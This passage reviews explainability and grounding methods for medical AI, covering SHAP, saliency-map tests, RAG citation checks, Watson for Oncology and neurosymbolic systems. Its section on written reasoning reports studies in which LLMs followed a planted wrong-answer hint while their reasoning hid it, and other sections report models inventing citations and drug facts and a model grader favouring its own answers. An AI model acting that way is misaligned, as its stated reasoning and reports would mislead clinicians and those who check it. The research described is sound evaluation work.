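SHAP can also explain models that use measurements such as age or blood results. It needs the model, the patient's values and a set of other patients for comparison, and it gives each feature a share of the prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The share of feature i is

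φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average prediction for people who match the patient on the features in S. The formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the prediction changes when i is revealed.

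Suppose a model uses only age and blood urea to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia, and it predicts 40% for one patient. Its average prediction is 10% overall, 20% for people of the patient's age, and 14% for people with the patient's urea level.

| Order in which the features appear | Age adds | Urea adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then urea | 10 points | 20 points |
| Urea, then age | 26 points | 4 points |
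| Average (the Shapley value) | 18 points | 12 points |

The two values add up to 30 points, the gap between the average prediction and this patient's. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that Shapley values are the only way to divide a prediction into a sum that has this property and two others. One of those two is that a feature's share must not fall when the model changes to rely on it more.

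The numbers are easy to misread. Urea's share is 12 points, but without the urea result the prediction would drop by 20 points, from 40% to 20%. The two figures differ because much of the risk comes from the combination of old age and high urea, and the method splits that part equally between them. Shapley values also describe the model, not the disease. In a model trained on the pneumonia records where asthma appeared to be protective, asthma would receive a negative value. That value would describe the model accurately, but using it to guide treatment would be dangerous.

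Another weakness is that calculating v(S) requires an assumption about the features outside S. A common shortcut is to fill them in with values from other patients, as if all features were independent. This can pair an upper blood pressure reading of 90 with a lower reading of 110, so the explanation depends partly on predictions for patients who could not exist. If the software instead accounts for correlations, a feature the model never uses can receive credit because it is correlated with one the model does use. The number of sets also doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

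### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation shows how a case could be changed so that the model would give a different, chosen outcome. If a model classed a mammogram as high risk, the explanation might be an image of the same breast with a smaller or smoother lesion. This suits the way people usually ask for reasons, since a doctor often wants to know why the answer was cancer rather than a harmless cyst.

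One counterfactual does not rule out others, since a different edit, perhaps to the density of the surrounding tissue, might also have changed the answer. As with Shapley values, a change that lowers the predicted risk would not necessarily help the patient.

Images pose a further problem because the software has to draw the altered picture and may change more than it should. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adds a finding of the user's choice to a real chest X-ray. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. But when asked to add a different finding, the tool often added an enlarged heart as well, in 35 to 50% of the images for most findings. If a classifier's output changes after such an edit, the enlarged heart may be the cause.

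### Testing heat maps for faithfulness

Nobody has a correct heat map to compare with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change substantially. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps as before. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. Such a method could outline a tumour even when the network cannot recognise tumours.

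Recent methods can have the same fault. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) compares heat-map methods on medical images and everyday photographs. Of the existing methods, LayerCAM was the best at placing its brightest point on the target, but its maps changed little when the classifier was randomised. Good localisation is therefore weak evidence that a map explains the model.

Passing the test does not prove much either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative. The result also depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed tests on specially built pictures containing several objects.

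Deletion tests check whether the highlighted regions matter to the prediction. Researchers remove parts of the image, starting with those ranked most important, and track the model's confidence, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. In insertion tests, they start from an empty image and restore the parts in the same order.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran both tests on seven kinds of heat map for a breast MRI classifier. They also varied how they removed each patch, using methods such as painting it black or attention masking, which makes the network leave the patch out of its calculations. The table gives the area under the confidence curve in the deletion test for three of the heat map methods and for patches removed at random. Lower is better.

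| Order of removal | Painted black | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all three methods look hardly better than chance, probably because the network had never processed such images and any black patch therefore disrupted it. Attention masking avoids this and shows clear differences. A developer who tested only with black patches might have discarded two reasonable methods.

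A good score does not identify a single correct explanation. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied in the deletion test with attention masking, but they produced noticeably different maps for breasts without a lesion. The classifier was correct on only 57% of test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues do not know whether the ranking would hold for stronger models.

Few medical studies have run any such test. The review for radiologists cites a survey of 490 deep learning studies in radiology published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one formally measured its quality.

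### Written reasoning

An LLM given a question, and sometimes an image, can write out a series of steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, along with its answer. Steps written before the answer can influence it, because the model generates each word from the words before it. But the text may still leave out something that influenced the answer or include steps that had no effect.

Radiologists can rate such reasoning highly even when it depends little on the image. For *CheXthought* (2026), Sharma, Long and colleagues had three radiologists score written interpretations of 300 chest X-rays without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. Human reasoning averaged 4.81 out of 5 and MedGemma 1.5's averaged 4.13. In a separate test, the researchers asked MedGemma and three other models to interpret an X-ray without giving them an image. All four reported abnormalities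 every time.

Sharma and colleagues then blacked out the part of each X-ray that showed the finding. MedGemma still reported the finding in 47.4% of cases, including 75% of the collapsed lungs. The researchers' own model, trained on radiologists' spoken reasoning and the areas they traced with a cursor, did so in only 4%. Training can evidently make reasoning depend more on the image, although that model also invented findings when it was given no image. Some of its success may also come from reacting to the black rectangle, which is as unnatural here as in the MRI test.

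*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. For each step of its reasoning, the model had to quote the words of the question that the step relied on. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and ran the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer.

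That suggests many of the steps were unnecessary, but it does not prove they were unfaithful. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a student who used all of them could lose one and still answer correctly. Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which they take as a further sign of unfaithfulness. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

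Their other main test gives clearer evidence, because the researchers controlled the cause. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to the question when B was wrong. If the model then switches to B, the hint is almost certainly the reason, and faithful reasoning should include it.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
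|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% of cases |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

In most of these cases, the reader would see a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign of where the answer came from. Claude was more open about the hint in its reasoning but followed it about as often as the other models did. In a hospital, the hint might be a referral letter that names the wrong diagnosis. These are 2025 models, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Afolabi and colleagues found mentions of the hint by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones.

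The rates also depend on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with six types of hint. One hint says that a Stanford professor favours the wrong answer. The paper warns that the explicit wording of its hints may make models both follow and mention them more often than in earlier work. *Unspoken Hints* (2025), which is not about medicine, reports that when the hint was just an answer, models often used it without saying so, but they were more likely to mention a hint in the form of an equation they had to work through. So a model that passes a test with one hint could still fail to mention another that influenced its answer.

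### Finding shortcuts during development

Post-hoc explanations have been more useful to developers looking for faults in a model. A classic case is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from different hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUROC of 0.861. The network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

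The researchers trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps showed that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. They also showed that covering the token would not solve the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital.

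These maps came from the network that identified hospitals, so they could not show that the pneumonia network used the same clues. Zech and colleagues found evidence that it did by varying the mix of training patients. When pneumonia was equally common among training patients from both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.739 on the hospitals' own patients and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases in training came from Mount Sinai, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the hospitals' own patients and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

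DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used an experiment to test what their explanations of a model suggested. Their heat maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. An image generator trained to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse, also repeatedly added or removed those markers. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This changed the model's predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did, confirming that the markers influenced them.

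Cooke and colleagues used their image editor in a more recent audit of four pretrained chest X-ray models. They added one finding to X-rays with no reported abnormality and checked the predictions for all the others. Those predictions changed in every model. Even in Ark+, where the effect was weakest, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seemed partly to detect that a patient was ill and then raise every score. Some of the increase may have been justified, because the edits sometimes also added an enlarged heart.

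The audit also led to a partial repair. Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on both real and edited X-rays, and its AUROC improved by 3 to 19% in internal tests and for five of six findings on outside data. But each edited image had only one added finding, and the new model tended to miss a finding when another was present. That could matter on a ward, where many patients have several conditions.

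An explanation can expose a shortcut only if a person can recognise the shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images although experts could see no sign of it. Comparing groups of patients works better than a heat map for such cues. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) describes a hip fracture model whose accuracy fell to chance once researchers balanced the test patients for personal and hospital factors, such as the scanner.

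### Looking inside the network

Other researchers study the features inside a network directly, but by 2026 this had produced little that a clinician could use. One method, TCAV, starts with images of a concept, such as lung nodules with spiky edges, and contrasting images of smooth ones. It finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets, then measures how often a shift in that direction raises the score for cancer. The result describes the model's general behaviour and does not explain one patient's diagnosis.

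Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 small classifiers at successive depths of MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. For collapsed lungs, the classifiers' confidence began to differ between patients with and without chest drains in the later layers, where earlier experiments had found that small, local shortcuts emerge. The evidence was tentative. Three of the five X-rays that the researchers checked by eye were labelled "no drain" but showed a drain, and a comparison between two scanner manufacturers included only four collapsed lungs from one of them. A developer can use findings like these to decide what to test next, but they give a doctor no reason to accept or reject a particular diagnosis.

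## Grounding answers in medical knowledge

An explanation can faithfully describe a model's reasoning even when that reasoning is medically wrong, so clinicians also need answers grounded in medical knowledge. Developers often try to ground answers with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to the question and an LLM answers from them. With RAG, a hospital can also replace an old guideline without retraining the model.

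### From question to cited answer

Suppose a pharmacist asks whether a 70-year-old with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 38 can keep taking 2 grams of metformin a day. The eGFR estimates how well the kidneys filter blood. Many guidelines recommend reviewing the metformin dose when the eGFR falls below 45 and stopping the drug below 30.

The developer splits guidelines and other texts into passages in advance. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) searched several collections, including one of 18 medical textbooks split into 125,847 passages of up to 1,000 characters each. Short passages are easier to match precisely, but splitting can separate a rule from its exceptions. If the thresholds of 45 and 30 end up in different passages, the search might return only one of them.

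An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning. It converts the pharmacist's question in the same way, and the software returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. This method, called dense retrieval, can match "poor kidney function" with "renal impairment". Keyword search, such as the widely used BM25 formula, instead scores passages by the words they share with the question. It works well for an exact drug name but can miss synonyms.

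Some systems combine keyword search and search by meaning with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a passage 1 / (60 + r) points for being at rank r in a list and adds up its points from both lists. A passage that comes third in both lists gets 2/63, or 0.0317. One that comes first by keywords and tenth by meaning gets 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, and ranks slightly lower.

A second model, such as a cross-encoder, can then rerank the best candidates. A cross-encoder processes the question and a passage together, which would take too long for millions of passages but is practical for a few dozen. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) compares several pipelines on American medical licensing questions. The best one combined dense retrieval, a cross-encoder and query reformulation, in which software rewrites the question before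 searching. The pharmacist's question might become "metformin maximum dose eGFR 30 to 45".

Finally, the software puts the top passages into the LLM's prompt and instructs it to answer and cite them. The LLM usually generates the citations as text, like the rest of the answer, so it can cite the wrong passage or a paper that does not exist. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrieves and cites sources in several passes to improve the citations.

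### Four kinds of failure

An answer with citations can still fail in four ways, and each needs a different check.

| Failure | Example for the metformin question | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The search misses the right source | It returns passages on metformin's side effects but none on kidney function | A list of the facts a good answer needs |
| The source is outdated or weak | It returns an American leaflet from before 2016, when the limits used blood creatinine instead of eGFR | The source's date and publisher |
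| The answer goes beyond its source | The passage recommends a dose review, and the LLM adds a maximum dose that is not there | The cited passage |
| The source does not fit the patient | The guideline assumes stable kidneys, but this patient's eGFR was 70 last week | The patient's record |

A list of references does little to distinguish these cases. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, argues that citations usually show only that a source exists, and sometimes not even that. Each claim has to be checked against the source to see whether the source supports it. Judging whether the source suits the user's situation takes further information, such as its age and the patients it covers.

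Searches often miss the right source. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine each stage of a typical RAG system on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the American licensing exam. The researchers used expert answers to compile 1,924 facts that good responses had to include. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages retrieved for each question contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of questions none did. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the required facts.

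The models then made poor use of the passages the search had found. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages, and fewer than half of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. Of all its references, 11% did not come from the retrieved passages. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, that figure was 34.5%, and when the researchers manually checked a sample of those references, they could not verify that 77% of them existed.

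An outdated source is harder to notice because the citation is real and the passage supports the claim. To keep the system from citing an old leaflet, someone has to remove it as well as add the new one.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, shows how advice can suit a disease and still be wrong for the patient. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes a case from the company's slides. For a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding, the program recommended chemotherapy plus bevacizumab. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

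Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer hospital whose doctors trained the program, told STAT that it believed the case was part of system testing and did not involve a real patient. The slides did not mention any harm to patients. Bevacizumab was an established lung cancer treatment, so a check that only compared the recommendation with lung cancer trials could have found support for it, even though the drug was dangerous for this particular man.

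The advice could also be wrong for the country where it was used. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 STAT investigation, reports that doctors outside the United States found the recommendations biased toward American patients and methods of care. In an unpublished Danish study, the program agreed with local doctors in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. In other countries, agreement reached 96% for some cancers.

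Watson's advice followed the preferences of the New York doctors, not the journal articles displayed next to it, which came from a separate search. According to the slides, one or two doctors trained the program for each type of cancer, using 106 to 635 invented patients. Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases by saying that old records do not reflect the newest standards of care. But the program was also slow to update. Mark Kris, its lead trainer at the hospital, called updating "a struggle" after the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer changed within a week.

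### Measuring whether sources support an answer

The standard way to detect answers that go beyond their sources is to split each answer into single statements and check each one against the cited documents. SourceCheckup automates this. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) first described it in the preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*. GPT-4 wrote questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic website, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions. The models under test answered with links to sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements, software downloaded the linked pages, and GPT-4 checked every statement in an answer against every source it cited.

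The results go into two measures:

- Statement-level support = statements supported by at least one source ÷ all statements
- Response-level support = responses with every statement supported ÷ all responses

If two answers contain four statements each and one of the eight statements has no support, statement-level support is 87.5% but response-level support is only 50%. A doctor who acts on whole answers should care about the lower figure, although an unsupported remark about diet reduces it as much as an unsupported dose does.

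In the preprint, three doctors checked whether the source supported the statement in 284 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88% of the time. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs. Depending on the model, 50 to 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the statements that cited them. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported.

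These figures describe older models. The method counts a statement as supported if any source in the answer backs it, even when the citation beside the statement is wrong, and it does not penalise irrelevant sources. Support is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because sources can be out of date and unsupported statements can still be true.

Some later studies fill part of this gap. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* uses an intermediate grade for partial support and rates the quality of each source separately. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* uses the individual claims to trace and correct errors in the answer. Other studies have experts judge whether statements are true. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent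 for clinical decision-making*, which tests an LLM system for cancer care, experts judged 91.0% of 245 statements correct, 6.5% incorrect and 2.4% potentially harmful.

### Clinical search tools

The most recent large comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), measured which answers doctors preferred, not whether citations supported those answers. It used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a specialised search tool. In the study, 149 American doctors compared pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 without knowing which system had written them. All three general models could search the web.

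OpenEvidence came first on every criterion. Its win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, was 24.7 points for accuracy and 38.8 for source quality. For accuracy, Claude and Gemini scored close to zero and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

The results on sources are weaker than they look. In the main analysis, doctors saw the answers without citations, so they could judge source quality only from what the text mentioned. A smaller group that saw the citations gave similar ratings. The median comparison took 127 seconds, which left little time to open a reference. Doctors who rated the same pair hardly agreed on which answer was easier to verify (κ = 0.09). OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it emailed completed it.

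Feng and colleagues contrast their result with an evaluation in which general tools outscored specialised ones, including OpenEvidence, on several criteria. Such rankings are commercially sensitive. A news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* reports that OpenEvidence demanded the retraction of a *Nature Medicine* study that compared it with general models, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and flawed methods. Three AI models graded the answers in part of that study.

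Feng and colleagues also tested the three general models as graders, giving them the same comparisons as the doctors. The models usually agreed with the doctors on the best system but not on the order of the others. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers on accuracy. Its rankings had an average correlation of −0.2 with the doctors' rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. These results are a reason to validate an AI grader against doctors for each task. They do not invalidate SourceCheckup, because checking whether a page contains a claim is a narrower task than choosing the better answer.

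### When retrieval helps and when it harms

Giving a model retrieved documents can make its answers less factual. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o retrieved passages, the share of its responses that experts rated factual fell from 68% to 62%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 39.5% to 38.5%.

The annotations suggest why. When the search found a required fact and GPT-4o cited the passage, it included the fact in 66.8% of cases, compared with 63.7% without retrieval. When the search missed a required fact, Llama included it in 39.4% of cases, compared with 46.7% without retrieval. So the passages seem to have led Llama to leave out facts it would otherwise have included. Statements that cited irrelevant passages were also less often correct.

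Kim and colleagues then rewrote the search queries and trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. This improved on ordinary RAG for all nine models they tested on medical exam questions. Compared with no retrieval, stronger models gained less, and the two strongest gained nothing. The small Llama model benefited most clearly. Its accuracy on 1,278 published case challenges rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the share of the dermatology cases in which it ranked the right diagnosis first rose by 10.5 points.

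Nourbakhsh and colleagues found similarly small effects across five open models, ten question sets and four document collections. Xiong and colleagues had earlier reported gains of up to 18%, mostly with models that are now old. The table shows the average accuracy of two Llama models on multiple-choice questions.

| Documents | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 86.4% |
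| PubMed abstracts | 80.9% | 86.9% |
| Medical textbooks | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Yahoo Answers | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| HealthCareMagic (patients' questions with doctors' replies) | 77.3% | 82.3% |

The larger model did about as well with posts from a public question site as with research abstracts. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how models use evidence, though Kim and colleagues' annotations show that the search is often also at fault. For open-ended questions, Nourbakhsh and colleagues mainly used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, so an answer with the wrong dose of metformin could score almost as well as one with the right dose.

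Exam questions also understate the value of retrieval in a hospital. A strong model may be able to answer them from its training data, but that data cannot include yesterday's change to the local antibiotic policy. Even when retrieval leaves accuracy unchanged, a relevant citation lets the pharmacist check the answer against its source.

### Conflicting guidelines

A search may also return two sound sources that disagree. Ordinary retrieval ranks passages by relevance to the question, so both can reach the LLM, which may pick one or blend them without mentioning the conflict. Feng and colleagues illustrate their rating screen with two answers about blood tests after weight-loss surgery, both of which refer to guidance from the same American surgical society. In one answer, the tests are due every three months in the first year and every six months in the second, while in the other they are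 due every three to six months in the first year and annually after that. A doctor who saw only one answer would have no reason to suspect that the other differed.

Watson's developers faced a conflict of this kind because Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferred treatments sometimes differed from the national cancer guidelines. STAT reports that Andrew Norden, an IBM deputy health chief, suggested starting from standard guidelines, adapting them to each location and labelling the hospital's own approach. IBM told STAT that it had since added national guidelines for several cancers. Labelling would at least have let a doctor in Denmark see which recommendations reflected the hospital's preferences.

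Software can also represent the disagreement explicitly. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (Saxena and Gaur, 2026) describes ArgRAG, a system designed for fact-checking that treats each retrieved passage as an argument for or against a claim, then calculates the claim's overall strength. Guidelines can also disagree because their authors weigh side effects or costs differently, and a score for the strength of the evidence cannot settle that kind of disagreement.

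### Searching graphs and ontologies

When the source is a knowledge graph, the software retrieves links between concepts instead of passages. For the metformin question, it first has to match "metformin" and "eGFR of 38" to entries in the graph. It can then follow links from the drug to its cautions. Any mistake in the matching carries through to the answer. An ontology such as SNOMED CT adds "is a" links, which let the software apply a caution about kidney disease to a more specific diagnosis, such as diabetic kidney disease, even if no text mentions the two together.

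A clinician can inspect the path through a knowledge graph that led to an answer, but a simple link loses detail. *Metformin – contraindicated in – kidney disease* leaves out the kidney function threshold and would wrongly rule out the drug for many patients. SNOMED CT contains no dosing advice, so a system still needs the guideline. GraphRAG keeps the documents and uses an LLM to build a graph from them. This helps with questions about a whole collection, but the LLM may extract a wrong link.

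Saxena and Gaur point out that ordinary RAG shows which documents it found but not why it chose them. They propose three neurosymbolic retrievers, which use explicit medical concepts in the search itself. One of them, MAR, is for conversations. At each turn t, it adds newly recognised symptoms to a set φ(t) and uses that set to shift the embedding of the patient's latest words, e:

e′ = e + α × W × φ(t)

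W is a table of learned numbers that gives each symptom a direction in the embedding space. The weight α rises with the number and severity of the symptoms and with the strength of the links between them in a knowledge graph. In Saxena and Gaur's example, a patient mentions low mood, then loss of pleasure, then sleeplessness and memories of a violent father. An ordinary retriever that handles each remark separately would find articles on depression, sleep and trauma. MAR is meant to find a document on assessing trauma-related depression.

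A clinician could read the list of symptoms and spot one that the patient never reported, but the numbers in W remain opaque. The formula also only adds symptoms, so if the software mistakes "my brain won't shut off" for mania, that error affects every later search unless someone can delete it.

Saxena and Gaur's second retriever, KG-Path RAG, looks up concepts one or two links away from the question in a knowledge graph and has an LLM add them to the query. In the simplest version, the document search still doesn't use the graph, so they propose training the two together. Their third retriever reorders the retrieved material to follow an established clinical procedure, so that an assessment of suicide risk, for example, comes before a recommendation for talking therapy. Their results on mental health risk assessment are preliminary.

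### NEURON

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, combined an ontology, a risk predictor and RAG in one system. It estimates how likely intensive care patients with acute heart failure are to die in hospital, then explains the estimate in English. The researchers trained the predictors on 9,294 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, and tested them on 3,951 others, with no patient in both groups.

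The basic predictors use 18 features, including age, blood pressure, urine output and whether the patient received certain heart drugs. To add medical knowledge, the researchers built a graph from the "is a" links in SNOMED CT. A method called Node2Vec gave each concept a list of numbers that reflects its position in the graph. For each admission, the researchers averaged the lists for all the patient's codes, giving more weight to more distinctive codes, to get 32 numbers. They also counted how many codes fell into each broad category of the ontology. The table shows the AUROC of four types of predictor as the researchers added this information.

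| Predictor | 18 features | Plus ontology numbers | Plus category counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many decision trees) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The ontology improved the ranking of patients by risk in all four cases, but it did not always help the models flag more of the patients who died. At the threshold the researchers used, adding the ontology lowered the share of these patients that XGBoost flagged from 20% to 18%. The neural network flagged 61% of the patients who died, but 70% of its alarms were false.

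To explain a prediction, NEURON uses SHAP to rank the features that contributed to it. Ordinary code then lists those features and the patient's values, which reduces the risk that the LLM will make them up. The retrieval layer adds the patient's SNOMED CT concepts, clinical notes from the same stay, and a small knowledge base. The researchers compiled this knowledge base from the literature, and it includes a threshold or usage rule for each feature. An LLM combines all of this into a narrative explanation. In one example, it links high blood urea and low urine output to poor blood flow to the kidneys, and low oxygen to fluid in the lungs.

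The 32 ontology numbers cannot be explained individually in this narrative, because nobody knows what any one of them means clinically. NEURON therefore merges them into a single factor, so part of what the ontology contributes to the prediction remains unexplained.

The researchers had a second LLM score the narratives and a plain text version of the SHAP results from 0 to 1. The narratives averaged 0.807 and the SHAP text 0.558. Nearly all of the difference came from how plausible, useful and easy to understand the text seemed. The two scored almost the same for faithfulness, at 0.761 and 0.753. In a separate check, the narratives gave the correct name, value and direction of risk for an average of 72% of the factors they should have covered.

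The LLM also added information that was not in its sources, despite explicit rules against this. A smaller model sometimes reported that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when the record showed neither.

No clinician has yet assessed the explanations, though Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan a survey. The 30 runs behind the scores reused the same patient data and retrieved evidence, so they show how repeatable the narratives are, not how well they work across patients. The researchers also did not compare the narratives with ones an LLM wrote without retrieval, so the higher scores could come from fluent prose instead of grounding. The 18 features cover the first 24 hours in intensive care, but an admission's codes and notes can include later complications. A test on current patients would need to exclude these, because a doctor making a prediction on the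 first day could not know about them.

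## Combining neural networks with logic

NEURON fed its predictors medical knowledge as 32 numbers that no doctor can interpret. Other neurosymbolic systems keep the knowledge as rules, and they differ mainly in where the rules go. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted the possible designs into six types, which Scaraggi and colleagues summarise. They range from ordinary neural networks to a full merger of learning and reasoning, which Kautz thought no existing system had achieved. In between, a symbolic program may call a network as a subroutine or work alongside one. Developers may also base a network's training regime on rules, or build the rules into its loss function or weights. Researchers have proposed several rival taxonomies and have not settled on one.

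It matters to a clinician whether the logical rules still run when the system assesses a patient. If they do, someone can inspect them, and editing a rule changes the next result. If developers used the rules only during training, the finished network may not follow them.

### Extracting findings and then applying rules

In the simplest design, a network turns raw data into named findings and a conventional program draws the conclusion. *Performance Comparison of a Neuro-Symbolic Large Language Model System Versus Human Experts* describes such a system for acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. A network picks out findings such as fever, white cell count and gallbladder wall thickness from clinical notes. Software matches each finding to the closest entry in a knowledge base, then applies guideline rules to derive a diagnosis. The program can print the rules it used, as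 MYCIN could.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Singh, Tenali and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to speech from verbal fluency tests. In these tests, a person has one minute to say as many words as possible that start with a given letter or belong to a category such as animals. The 162 recordings came from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, and the speakers were either healthy or had mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a decline in memory or thinking that sometimes precedes Alzheimer's disease.

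A speech recognition model transcribes the recording and marks the time of each word. MedGemma then extracts the patient's answers in a fixed format, and short programs calculate eight markers from them. Suppose a patient says "cat, dog, cow, pig, horse" in ten seconds, and the word list groups the first two as pets and the others as farm animals. The programs count five valid words, two clusters and one switch between clusters, and calculate a rate of 0.5 words per second. Other markers use published data on how common each word is and the age at which people usually learn it.

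The software next labels each marker high or low and estimates how often it is low in each group. For this it uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with probabilities attached. There were too few recordings to learn the diagram reliably, so an LLM drew it. The LLM's diagram included 80% of the links in an expert's version, but 43% of the LLM's links were not in that version.

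The system produces statements about groups, such as "cognitive impairment lowers the number of words", and does not diagnose anyone, despite the paper's title. It agreed with the experts on all seven relationships they had listed beforehand. With two groups and two levels per marker, the method reports a direction unless the groups are exactly equal, so reporting one shows little by itself. Getting all seven right is better evidence, since independent coin tosses would do so only once in 128 tries. The system reported nine further relationships. The experts agreed with eight and were unsure about the ninth, that impaired people use longer words in the letter task.

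Singh and colleagues also tried sending rejected words back to the LLM. If a patient appears to say a word with the wrong first letter, the LLM suggests a similar-sounding word with the right one. This brought the results slightly closer to manual annotation. But the LLM makes the correction without access to the recording, so it could erase a real mistake by the patient.

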